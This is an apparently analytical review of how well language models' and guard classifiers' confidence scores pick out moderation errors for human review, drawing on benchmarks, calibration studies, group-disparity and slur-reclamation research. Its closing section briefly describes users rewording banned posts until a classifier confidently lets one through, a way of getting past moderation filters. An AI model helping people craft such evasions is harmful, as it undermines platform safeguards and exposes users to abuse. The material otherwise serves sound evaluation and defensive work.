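A model could get these results just by having lower confidence on the harder benchmarks. Hu checked for this in two ways. The first was to send the less confident half of each benchmark to review and average the seven selective risks. The second was to convert each confidence score to a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation for its benchmark, and rank all the items together. All the figures below are for 50% coverage.

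| Model | Random | Pooled | Within benchmarks | Z-scored, then pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 19.3% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 29.9% | 29.6% |

The within-benchmark results are the more direct check, and they still show the gains. Compared with the pooled ranking, four models change by 1.3 points or less, and OLMo and Llama do better.

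OLMo's improvement probably comes from its overconfidence on BeaverTails. It missed 94% of the harmful items there and was wrong on about half of all items, yet its average confidence was about 94%. On Aegis, it was wrong on about 31% of items, with an average confidence of about 70%. We estimated both averages from its accuracy and ECE. A pooled queue therefore sends many Aegis items to review before it reaches the less accurate BeaverTails decisions. Reviewing half of each benchmark avoids this by sending more BeaverTails items to review.

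With z-scoring, both Qwen models and Gemma lose 70% to 76% of their advantage over random abstention. Z-scoring changes how many items from each benchmark go to review, but it keeps the order of items within each benchmark, and the within-benchmark results show that this order is good. The loss therefore doesn't show that most of these models' gain came from telling benchmarks apart.

Hu doesn't explain the loss, but a likely cause is that these models' scores are clustered near the top of the scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has 90 items with a confidence of 1.00 and 10 with 0.80, and a hard one has 70 with 1.00 and 30 with 0.80. The easy benchmark has an average of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so its most confident items get a z-score of 0.33. The hard one has an average of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so its most confident items get 0.65. Those 70 items then rank above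 every item from the easy benchmark. As a result, the system automates decisions on items from the hard benchmark and sends reviewers items from the easy one that the model probably got right.

The models' average confidence supports this explanation. Adding accuracy to ECE gives about 99% for the two Qwen models and Gemma, the three that lose most of their gain. For Mistral, Llama and OLMo, which lose nothing, it gives 94%, 90% and 80%. (The sum equals average confidence if a model is overconfident at every level. The six sums average 94%, the same as the average confidence in Hu's chart.)

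The z-scored column is therefore weak evidence against these models' rankings. But it shows that a platform can lose most of the benefit of a good score by standardising it separately for each source.

### Which confidence score worked best

Hu also compared three scores by AURC, where lower is better. The "Random" column is each model's error rate.

| Model | Random | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement among five answers |
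|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Token probability was best for every model. Stated confidence was a close second for most models, so it is a useful alternative when a service doesn't provide token probabilities.

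Agreement among repeated answers did only slightly better than random abstention, closing 6% to 17% of the gap to a perfect ordering. The models answered with a single letter, and repeating such answers adds little information. If a model chooses an option with 99% probability, five runs will all agree about 95% of the time, so most items tie at the highest agreement score.

OLMo's stated confidence is the study's clearest example of good calibration without good ranking. Its ECE was 0.040, the lowest of any model's token probability or stated confidence before correction, but its AURC was 0.305, against 0.322 for random abstention. Someone choosing a score by ECE would therefore have picked one that was little better than random abstention at sending errors to human review.

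Over 20 random splits of the items, the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so the temperature fits also indicated that all six models were overconfident. Mistral improved the most, with its ECE falling from 0.198 to 0.035, a factor of 6.0. OLMo improved the least, from 0.125 to 0.048, a factor of 2.8. A single temperature doesn't change the order of the items, so the comparison with random abstention stayed the same. Before temperature scaling, OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had the same ECE, 0.125, although by capture rate OLMo was the worst at ranking its errors and Qwen2.5-32B was the best.

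### The four guard models

Hu tested the guards on the same items, except those from Ethics, because the guards are not designed to judge everyday morality. Hu took each guard's confidence from the probabilities of its label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Hu gives no random baseline for the guards, so the last column estimates one. Under random abstention, a guard's expected AURC equals its error rate, which on balanced items is roughly the average of its false-alarm and miss rates.

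| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC | AURC under random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 | 0.197 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 | 0.120 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 | 0.270 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.177 |
| Average of the general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 | 0.256 |

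All four guard models beat random abstention by a wide margin. Three of them also have a better AURC than the average general-purpose model, mostly because they make fewer mistakes. Aegis and Llama Guard 3 close nearly 60% of the gap between random and perfect ordering, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma close a little over 40%. The general-purpose models close about half on average. WildGuard has the best AURC of the four guards but is only third best at ranking its errors. Specialised training therefore made the guards more accurate without clearly making them better at ranking their own errors.

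Some of these figures overstate the guards' performance, because WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. ShieldGemma's figures understate its performance, because its policy covers only four types of harm and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. If a platform prohibits something that a guard's policy doesn't cover, the guard may label the content safe with high confidence, and a confidence-based queue won't send it to human review.

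### How far these results reach

The six general-purpose models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B has the best results, but Hu trusts it least. It ran only once, at lower numerical precision on four of the seven benchmarks, so Hu left it out of the official ranking.

The items are in English, and the models made a yes-or-no decision about each one. Half of the items are harmful, a far higher share than on most platforms. Hu also doesn't break down the errors by dialect or by the group a post is about, so a score that works well overall could still work badly for some users.

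The results also depend on how the prompt assigns letters to answers. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "leave alone", Llama's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flagged) fell from 100% to 42% on Ethics and from 97% to 33% on XSTest. OLMo's rate on Ethics rose from 3% to 73%. A large share of these models' errors therefore seems to come from a preference for one letter. Hu tested the swap on only three benchmarks and did not repeat the abstention comparison, so we don't know whether Llama's and OLMo's rankings would still be poor with the letters swapped.

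### Earlier tests with smaller classifiers

Researchers were testing similar queues before general-purpose language models took over moderation. Kivlichan and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers based on BERT, an early language model from Google, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments, a collection from about 50 English-language news sites. Testing on Civil Comments simulated use on a platform whose comments differ from the training data. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, compared with about 2.5% of those in Civil Comments.

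The main question was which comments people should read first. A common practice was to start with the comments the classifier rated most toxic. The alternative was to start with the ones it was most uncertain about, measured by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. This score is highest when p is 0.5.

The study didn't plot random review, but a random ordering would have an AUPR equal to the basic classifier's error rate, which was 0.077 on the Wikipedia comments and 0.037 on the Civil Comments. Ordering by uncertainty gave 0.405 and 0.358, about five and ten times as high. This is probably partly because most comments in both collections are plainly harmless, and a classifier can be confidently right about them. Safety-Flag's balanced items don't include that large, easy majority.

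Sorting comments by uncertainty caught more errors than sorting by toxicity when people reviewed only a small share of them. Sorting by toxicity caught more once people reviewed over about 15% of comments on Wikipedia, or about 2% on Civil Comments. This happened because most of the classifier's errors were false alarms. Suppose it flags 50 comments out of 1,000, 30 of them wrongly, and misses 7 toxic ones. Sorting by toxicity puts all 50 flagged comments first, so 50 reviews find all 30 false alarms. Sorting by uncertainty spends some of those reviews on comments just below the threshold, where there are few errors to find. When toxic comments are rarer, the classifier flags fewer comments, so sorting by toxicity pulls ahead after fewer reviews.

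Reviewing only flagged comments never catches the toxic ones the model missed. Kivlichan and colleagues preferred to measure how well the model and reviewers together separate toxic from harmless comments across all thresholds. By that measure, choosing comments for review by uncertainty did better than choosing them by toxicity at every queue size from 0.1% to 20%. On Wikipedia, switching from toxicity to uncertainty also helped more than any change to the model.

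Their conclusion about focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy examples, looks doubtful. They concluded that it made the classifiers more accurate but their uncertainty estimates less useful. On Civil Comments, the basic classifier's AUPR fell from 0.358 to 0.302, but its error rate also fell, from 3.7% to 2.1%, which can lower AUPR by itself. Compared with random review, AUPR rose from about 10 times as high to about 15 times. Error-detection AUROC, which doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, rose slightly on Civil Comments and from 0.923 to 0.941 on Wikipedia.

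### When to stop reviewing

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, used random review as a baseline for deciding how many items people should review. They plotted the accuracy of the whole system against the share of items that people review. Random review gives a straight line rising from the model's own accuracy to 100%, while confidence-based review gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. They set the share to review at the point where the curve is furthest above the line.

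The researchers tested the rule with three types of neural network on toxic Wikipedia comments, film reviews and newsgroup posts. On the Wikipedia comments, the best network was 94.1% accurate on its own. The rule stopped after people had reviewed 23.9% of the comments, which caught about 89% of the errors and raised the system's accuracy to 99.37%. Random review would have to cover about 89% of the comments to catch as many. The paper's reported saving of up to 73.3% over random review comes from this comparison.

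It is easy to work out what the rule means. The gap between the curve and the line stops growing when the two have the same slope. The line's slope is the model's error rate, e, and the curve's slope is the chance that the model was wrong on the next item in the queue. So the rule stops reviewing when

chance that the next decision is wrong = e

Andersen and Maalej argue that beyond this point, choosing items by uncertainty becomes less effective than choosing them at random. That is true only if the random items come from the whole original set, including the most uncertain items, which reviewers have already checked. In the Wikipedia example, about 0.8% of the remaining decisions were wrong, while the next item in the queue had about a 6% chance of being wrong, so continuing down the queue would still have worked much better than picking from the remaining comments at random.

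The rule also stops at an odd point, which depends on the error rate. With an error rate of 6%, it keeps sending items to review until finding one more error takes about 17 reviews, while with a rate of 11% it stops at about nine. The rule ignores what a review costs and how much damage an error does. Bachar and colleagues include such costs when they decide what to escalate, as a later section explains.

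The researchers assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that new posts will resemble the test data, and they acknowledge both assumptions as further limits of the study.

### Newer guards and models

There is less evidence on newer systems, and much of it doesn't answer the same question. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a guard built on a diffusion language model, and compares its confidence with that of other guards. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate, but it had a higher ECE than LLaDA-Guard and made more errors with a confidence above 90%. This could matter to a platform that automates every decision above that threshold. But like the earlier calibration results for guard models, the comparison doesn't show which guard would be better at sending its errors to human review.

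*CorrectGuard*, a paper by a team at Microsoft, compares its results with random abstention, but its confidence scores come from a separate model. The team tested Qwen3Guard-8B, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text. The separate model saw only the text and the moderation model's verdict, and estimated whether the verdict was right. The team trained it on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all 13.

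Without any ranking, the guards' AURCs were between 0.33 and 0.44. The best second model for each guard lowered them to between 0.17 and 0.22. Some of the improvement could come from recognising which dataset a text resembles, since the curves pool all 13. But a second model based on Phi-4 also had an average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 within individual datasets, so it could tell right verdicts from wrong ones on similar material. The results depended heavily on which second model was used. One based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of only 0.55 for Qwen3Guard.

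GPT-5.4 also judged the verdicts after seeing ten examples. The service didn't reveal token probabilities, so GPT-5.4 could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", which isn't enough to draw a risk-coverage curve. The verdicts it called incorrect could still be sent to human review. For Granite Guardian, about 75% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 42% of all the guard's verdicts. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 54% and 32%. These are averages over the datasets, but they suggest that a strong language model can identify another model's mistakes much better than chance.

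None of these studies tests how well the strongest commercial models of 2026 rank their own moderation errors. Hidden token probabilities are one obstacle.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* is the broadest test of newer models' own confidence. It tests two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text and instructions but return a choice and a confidence score instead of writing an answer. It measures their accuracy when their confidence is at least 0.8. We calculated the normalised gains below ourselves, with 0% for random abstention and 100% for a perfect ordering.

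| Model and benchmark | Error rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Bluesky posts | 13.3% | 71.9% | 5.7% | 57% |
| Jev, Facebook hate-speech policies | 49.0% | 35.5% | 24.2% | 51% |
| Jev, offensive tweets (OLID) | 26.5% | 54.6% | 14.5% | 45% |
| Jev, Reddit rules, six large communities | 34.9% | 45.0% | 20.5% | 41% |
| Jev, Reddit rules, full test set | 46.4% | 41.0% | 32.4% | 30% |
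| Jev, offensive posts (HateXplain) | 33.9% | 48.3% | 25.1% | 26% |
| Laya, Bluesky posts | 34.0% | 19.2% | 36.6% | −8% |

Jev beat random abstention on every benchmark, but its normalised gain on Bluesky posts was more than twice that on HateXplain. A score that works on one kind of content may not work as well on another.

The information a model receives also affects how well its uncertainty estimates detect errors, and not always in the same direction as its accuracy. In a separate test on the six Reddit communities, Jev received up to five similar comments that moderators had already decided. It was most accurate, at 71.2%, when it received only those past decisions, but that setup also had the lowest error-detection AUROC of the six tested, 0.612. Adding the text of the rules that appeared in the training data lowered accuracy slightly, to 69.5%, and raised AUROC to 0.728.

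Laya did worse than random abstention on the Bluesky posts. The 19% of decisions it was most confident in were wrong 36.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for all its decisions. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, so it could be chance, but sending the other 81% of posts to human review did not make the automated decisions more reliable. On the Reddit comments, two of Laya's six setups had error-detection AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.489, about the 0.5 expected by chance.

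## When confidence does no better than chance, or worse

An AUROC near 0.5, like Laya's on the Reddit comments, shows that a confidence score isn't separating right decisions from wrong ones, but not why. The model may give almost every decision the same confidence, or the score may depend on something that stopped mattering when the content changed. A score with a good overall AUROC can also fail for one group of users. A tester can usually tell these problems apart by looking at where the errors fall.

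### Almost every answer gets the same score

Cacioli's tests of 20 language models include two clear cases of a flat confidence score. The 524 questions came in six groups, covering skills such as learning, attention and social reasoning. The four-level confidence score ranked kept answers above withdrawn ones, and the betting question separated the answers within each set.

Cacioli first screened the models by how they used these options. The fourteen that passed averaged an AUROC of 0.624, with scores from 0.539 (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.717 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). One of the screen's checks measures how confidence correlates with correctness, so models that pass should do better on AUROC almost by construction. Cacioli acknowledges that the two are closely related.

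Gemini 3.1 Pro (AUROC 0.522) failed the screen because it kept nearly all its answers. It withdrew 18, one of which was wrong. Eighteen answers drawn at random would also have contained one error on average. Qwen 80B Think (AUROC 0.518) withdrew only five answers.

The yes-or-no questions are probably part of the problem. Among the fourteen models that passed, those that kept more of their answers tended to have lower AUROCs (rank correlation −0.80). A finer scale or token probabilities might separate the tied answers, so when one kind of score does no better than chance, that is a reason to try another before rejecting the model.

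A reader can spot a flat score by counting how many decisions share the highest value, then comparing the error rates at that value and below it. This is safer than relying on reported gains in accuracy. Qwen 80B Think's accuracy supposedly rose by 3.6 percentage points on its more confident half, about half of the largest possible gain. A score with an AUROC of 0.518 shouldn't produce a gain that large. The likely cause is that ties were left in file order, as suspected earlier for Gemma 3 1B.

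### DeepSeek-R1's upside-down score

DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031, which is far too low to be bad luck. It was right on 85.3% of all questions, but on only 55.1% of the 30% it was most confident about and 11.3% of the most confident tenth. Cacioli's percentages work out to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 24 | 71 | 95 |
| Withdrawn | 423 | 6 | 429 |

A platform that trusted this score would automatically accept most of the errors and send people mostly correct answers. The score is still informative, because reversing it would raise the AUROC to 0.969. If the platform reviewed the 95 kept answers first, it would find 71 of the 77 errors, compared with about 14 in a random draw of the same size. Reversing Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would only change its AUROC from 0.522 to 0.478, because that score is flat and barely separates errors from correct answers.

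An AUROC of 0.969 would also make DeepSeek-R1 by far the best of the 20 models at spotting its own errors, which is hard to believe. The results for individual question groups suggest another explanation. Cacioli gives DeepSeek-R1's AUROC for only two of the six groups, with 0.504 on the questions about metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and 0.000 on the 72 questions about "prospective regulation". The other four entries are blank, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 made no errors there and AUROC can't be calculated without at least one right and one wrong answer.

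If that's correct, all 77 errors were in those two groups. The counts would then be consistent with DeepSeek-R1 getting 71 of the 72 prospective questions wrong, keeping those 71 answers, and withdrawing nearly everything else. Such a complete failure would be odd, because Claude Opus 4.6 made only about 33 errors on the whole test and so must have got at least 39 of the same 72 questions right. Perhaps DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood the format of those questions, or the scoring program misread its answers. Cacioli doesn't examine either possibility but warns that the results are specific to the keep-or-withdraw and betting questions.

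On this reading, the reversed score mostly identifies one group of questions, which is the pooled-sources problem with the sign changed. It would do no better than chance on a test of only metacognition questions, where its AUROC is 0.496.

A tester can easily check whether an inversion comes from the format by reading a few dozen raw replies, asking the question the other way round ("would you change this answer?"), and comparing the result with a different score for the same answers. If the inversion depends on the wording, it is a format problem. Hu's experiment with swapped option letters showed how much a small format change can affect even the decisions themselves.

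A platform can use an inverted score if the inversion appears within each kind of content and again on new items. The tester has to choose the direction on one set of items and test it on another, because picking the better direction after seeing the results always gives an AUROC of at least 0.5. With 30 errors in a large test set, a useless score would average about 0.543 if its direction were picked this way.

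### Confidence based on old data

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studied a confidence score that failed because the data changed over time. Doku trained a model on earlier film ratings from the MovieLens collection and had it predict later ones. The score was the number of ratings the user had given or the number the film had received, whichever was smaller, because the model was expected to be more reliable where it had seen more data.

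The table shows the root mean square error (RMSE, a typical gap between predicted and actual ratings) for the predictions the system kept. The last column uses disagreement between five separately trained models.

| Predictions withheld | Random | Rating count | Disagreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.028 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.026 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
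| 15% | 1.024 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.028 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

With a good score, the error should fall at every step. When rating counts were the score, it rose in three of the five steps, the same number as under random abstention. Doku presents this as the main sign of failure, but the number of rises doesn't distinguish fluctuation from a steady increase. Under random abstention, the error fluctuated around 1.027, while under the count-based score it climbed steadily after 10% abstention. By 25%, the count-based score gave a higher error than either random abstention or no abstention.

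The same figures show that the predictions the system withheld between the 10% and 20% marks caused this. Their RMSE was about 0.91, well below the overall 1.027, so the score was removing some of the model's better predictions.

Doku calls such a band an inversion zone and proves that only an inversion zone can make accuracy fall as a system withholds more decisions. When the threshold rises from a to b, the system stops automating the decisions with scores between a and b. The old accuracy was a weighted average of the accuracy in that band and the accuracy above b. Removing the band therefore lowers accuracy exactly when the band was more accurate than the decisions above it.

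This condition is stricter than beating chance, since a score can have an inversion zone and still do well at the coverage a platform uses. But testers can check it easily by dividing the decisions into bands by confidence and looking for a band with a lower error rate than the decisions with higher confidence.

Doku's explanation is that a count measures how much data the model has, which helps only when a lack of data is the main cause of errors. In a second test, the model had to predict ratings by users it had never seen, and the confidence score was the number of ratings each film had received. Withholding 25% of predictions cut the RMSE from 1.057 to 1.012, with an improvement at every step. In the time-split test, the problem was changing tastes. A user with hundreds of old ratings got a high confidence score even if those ratings no longer described what the user liked.

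Adjusting the thresholds didn't help. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks and reset the thresholds on each block before moving to the next. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average RMSE was 1.032, slightly worse than the 1.028 with fixed thresholds. New thresholds can change how many predictions the system withholds, but they can't identify which users with many ratings have changed their preferences. A score based on how recent the data was did better, with an RMSE of 1.018 when 25% of predictions were withheld, and disagreement between models did best.

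Doku also trained a classifier to predict which ratings the main model would get badly wrong, much like the second models described earlier. Its AUROC was 0.711 on the training data and 0.624 on later ratings, so it lost about 40% of its advantage over chance but still did better than chance. Using learned error predictions to withhold 25% of the ratings reduced the RMSE to 1.016.

As Doku acknowledges, the evidence for failure under changing data comes mainly from this one dataset. Few moderation systems would use a count of past posts as their only confidence score. But a language model's confidence also depends on what its training data looked like, and a word that was harmless in that data can become an insult later. One way to look for this problem is to sort the test items by date and calculate the gain over random abstention separately for each period. If the gain shrinks towards the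 present, the score is probably going out of date. (Noticing this on a live system, where most items have no labels, is a harder problem that a later section takes up.)

### The same post in another form

Content also varies at any given time, because many people mix languages within a sentence or write one language in another's alphabet. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on English hate speech, then tested it on 3,017 posts in three forms: English, a mixture of Tamil and English, and Tamil. They generated the mixed versions with a program, checked 500 by hand and filtered out poor examples.

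They compared three ways of choosing posts for review. The first allowed a post if its estimated probability of being hateful was below 0.031, flagged it if the probability was above 0.80, and sent everything in between to people. The second was a single confidence threshold, which automated any decision with a confidence of at least 0.965. The third ran the first method on both the English and the mixed version of a post, and sent the post to review if the two results differed. The researchers set all the thresholds on English posts. These are the results for the mixed versions:

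| Method | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Single confidence threshold | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Disagreement between versions | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

Disagreement between versions let through far fewer hateful posts than the confidence threshold and needed fewer reviews, but it flagged more harmless posts. With all errors weighted equally, disagreement made fewer errors overall only if more than about 52% of the posts were hateful.

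The study has no random baseline, but the table has enough data to calculate one for the disagreement method. That method sent people every post that the two thresholds would have sent, plus another 5.8% of all posts. If those extra posts had been chosen at random from those handled automatically, the share of harmless posts flagged would have fallen from 10.4% to about 9.5%. It fell to 4.6%, so disagreement was much better than chance at finding errors.

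The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the disagreement method had access to a clean English version of each post. A real platform would have to translate each post, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues didn't test that step.

The model's confidence was still of some use on mixed text. The single threshold requires a probability above 0.965 to flag a post, compared with 0.80 for the pair of thresholds. That change cut the share of harmless posts flagged to 3.2%, whereas reviewing the same number of extra posts at random would have left about 8.6%. The threshold failed, however, because it sent 19.7% of English posts, 41.7% of mixed posts and 78.6% of Tamil posts to review. With a fixed number of reviewers, those posts would fill the queue.

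MetaHateBERT, another model in the study, had a more dangerous problem. When it went from English to mixed text, the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%, while the share it sent to review fell slightly, from 46.3% to 44.3%. Reviewers therefore didn't see the new errors, and a platform that monitored only the size of its review queue would not have detected the problem.

Testers can look for both problems by rewriting a sample of posts without changing their meaning. The first problem lengthens the review queue, and the second adds errors to the automated decisions. The multilingual BERT model gave a different result for 26.5% of posts when the English was mixed with another language. For example, it allowed the English version of a harmless statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, but flagged the mixed version.

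### Better overall, worse for one group

A score can beat random abstention on the whole test set but do worse than random for some of the people whose posts are in it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), using image and text classifiers on five datasets where models often rely on a misleading clue. In one medical dataset, most patients with fluid around the lungs had already received a chest drain. A model could learn to rely on the drain and then classify a patient with fluid but no drain as healthy, with high confidence.

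On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-off group often didn't. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the worst-off group's accuracy fell. On CivilComments, the news-site comments Kivlichan and colleagues also used, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and never gained more than 10 percentage points until the model was classifying so few comments that the results were mostly noise.

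This is surprising at first, because the worst-off group has the most errors to remove. Jones and colleagues explain it using the margin, which is the model's confidence with a minus sign if the decision is wrong. A decision with a margin of −2 is confidently wrong, and one with a margin of 0.1 is barely right. Abstention removes decisions with margins close to zero, both right and wrong. They proved that this raises a group's accuracy if the group started at 50% or higher and lowers it otherwise, for a wide class of distributions that includes the bell curve.

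Suppose 90% of posts come from group A and 10% from group B. Both groups' margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 1 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The platform sends every post with confidence below 1 to review.

| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 84% | 40% | 80% |
| Share sent to review | 48% | 67% | 50% |
| Accuracy of automated decisions | 96% | 32% | 91% |

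Group B's automated decisions are less accurate than before, even though the overall result looks excellent and people review two-thirds of the group's posts. This happens because the model's confident decisions stay automated, and for group B most of those are wrong.

Reviewers who never make mistakes would still reduce wrong decisions in group B from 60% of posts to 23%. But reviewing the same number of group B's posts at random would reduce them to 20%. As with pooled sources, the right baseline for a group is therefore random review within that group.

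An accuracy below 50% is extreme for a whole community, but not for a particular kind of post, such as those OLMo-2-7B confidently misses on BeaverTails. For posts like those, sending the least confident decisions to review could easily be worse than choosing at random.

Changing the confidence score may not be enough. Jones and colleagues tried both the top probability and a method that runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Both gave too much confidence to wrong answers in the worst-off groups. They had more success with models trained to do as well as possible on whichever group was doing worst. When groups started with similar accuracy, abstention improved their accuracy at about the same rate. Training this way needs a group label for every example, which a platform may not have and may not want to collect. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* instead proposes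 a condition called sufficiency, which roughly requires a given score to mean the same thing whichever group a post belongs to. The paper proves that abstention then improves results for every group.

### Being sent to review more often

Group B in the example can also complain that people check its posts more often. A platform may see this as extra care, but a user's post can stay hidden until someone reviews it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such treatment could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. The paper is a legal argument based on hypothetical cases and includes no measurements of any platform.

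Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that doesn't mention a protected characteristic, such as race or sexual orientation, can still be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. According to Sargeant and colleagues, a confidence threshold applied to everyone would count as such a rule, and the disadvantage could be delay, lost income or less consistent decisions. The platform could defend the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as more accurate moderation.

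They think this defence would probably fail because a less discriminatory alternative exists, which they call selective friction. The system could show the reviewer an uncertain prediction with a low-confidence warning instead of hiding it. Their conclusion seems stronger than their evidence. They accept that reviewers may misread such warnings or agree with the model too readily, and that extra human review might help the affected groups by adding cultural knowledge the model lacks. They say the effect on protected groups has to be tested case by case. A warning also doesn't reduce the delay, since a person still has to look at the post.

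Their analysis raises a difficulty for the obvious technical fix, setting a separate threshold for each group. Treating people differently because of a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination, which UK law almost never allows a defendant to justify. A platform could therefore find a group disadvantage in its test results but face legal risk if it applied the simplest fix.

Evidence that models are less certain about some groups is weaker than this debate suggests. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 hate-speech models with labels from white and non-white men and women, and concluded that the models were generally more uncertain about labels from non-white people. But its measure is the difference between one group's results and everyone's results combined, so a group that supplied most of the labels will score low almost automatically. On one of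 the two datasets, the lowest values were mostly for non-white men. The study also grouped the people who labelled the posts, not those who wrote them.

### Confident mistakes about slurs

Some posts contain a word that strongly but wrongly suggests hate. For example, members of a community may use a slur for their own group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclamation. A model that has learned to treat the slur as proof of hate is likely to mislabel these posts with high confidence.

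Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test from 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with other slurs and asked gender-queer annotators whether the results were harmful. The large language models they tested performed worst on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the targeted group, where the context should have helped most. F1 scores on these texts were 0.24 at most, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

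Dorn and colleagues took the tweets from a larger collection, choosing ones that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had rated as highly toxic. These posts looked like confident false alarms, so the test is a good source of hard cases, but its error rates will be higher than those for a typical sample of reclaimed slurs.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight newer systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, with at least five labels per post from members of the relevant community. Neither specialised guards such as WildGuard nor general models such as GPT-4o reliably agreed with the community. All of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

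The written policies may contribute to these errors. Chance and Chang point out that ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy mentions racial slurs by name, whereas Llama Guard 3's prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a reclaimed slur doesn't do. The training labels are another likely cause. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that annotators are more likely to call a comment abusive if it is in African American English, and that false-alarm rates for this dialect can reach 46%. That paper's method reduced false alarms by only 2 to 3%. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) found that two other techniques had little or no effect on the gap between dialects.

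Biased labels can also hide the problem from a tester. If the people who labelled the test set made the same mistake as those who labelled the training set, a confident false alarm counts as a correct decision. The confidence score then appears to rank errors well because the worst errors aren't counted as errors. This is a good reason to have members of the affected community relabel the relevant posts.

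None of these studies reports whether the systems were less confident when they were wrong, so they don't show how well a review queue would work. A model could wrongly flag a reclaimed slur with only 55% confidence, and the case could then be sent to a person. Researchers could easily test this on systems that provide a confidence score.

Even a test that includes such posts can miss the failure if it reports only one overall score. Suppose 10 of the model's 200 errors in the thousand-post example involve reclaimed slurs, and the model is more confident about them than about any correct decision. If AUROC is 0.80 for the other 190 errors, it is 0.76 for all 200. The 10 errors lower the score by only 0.04, but a queue of the 300 least confident posts would contain none of them.

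### Coded language and evasion

Coded language causes the opposite error. Suppose a group of users starts using the name of a fruit as an insult for an ethnic minority. A model that hasn't learned the code treats the insult as an ordinary sentence about fruit and leaves it unflagged with high confidence. Repeated runs, or several models trained on the same old data, will make the same mistake. The confidence score can reflect uncertainty between meanings the model has learned, but not the possibility of a meaning it hasn't.

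Confidence does even worse on text written to evade a filter, because the author can keep trying. Suppose each rewording of a banned post has a 10% chance of getting a confident "leave alone" verdict. An author who tries ten independent rewordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The author then reposts that version, and other people copy it. A test on ordinary posts would put the model's miss rate at 10%, but the versions that reach the public would all be high-confidence misses.

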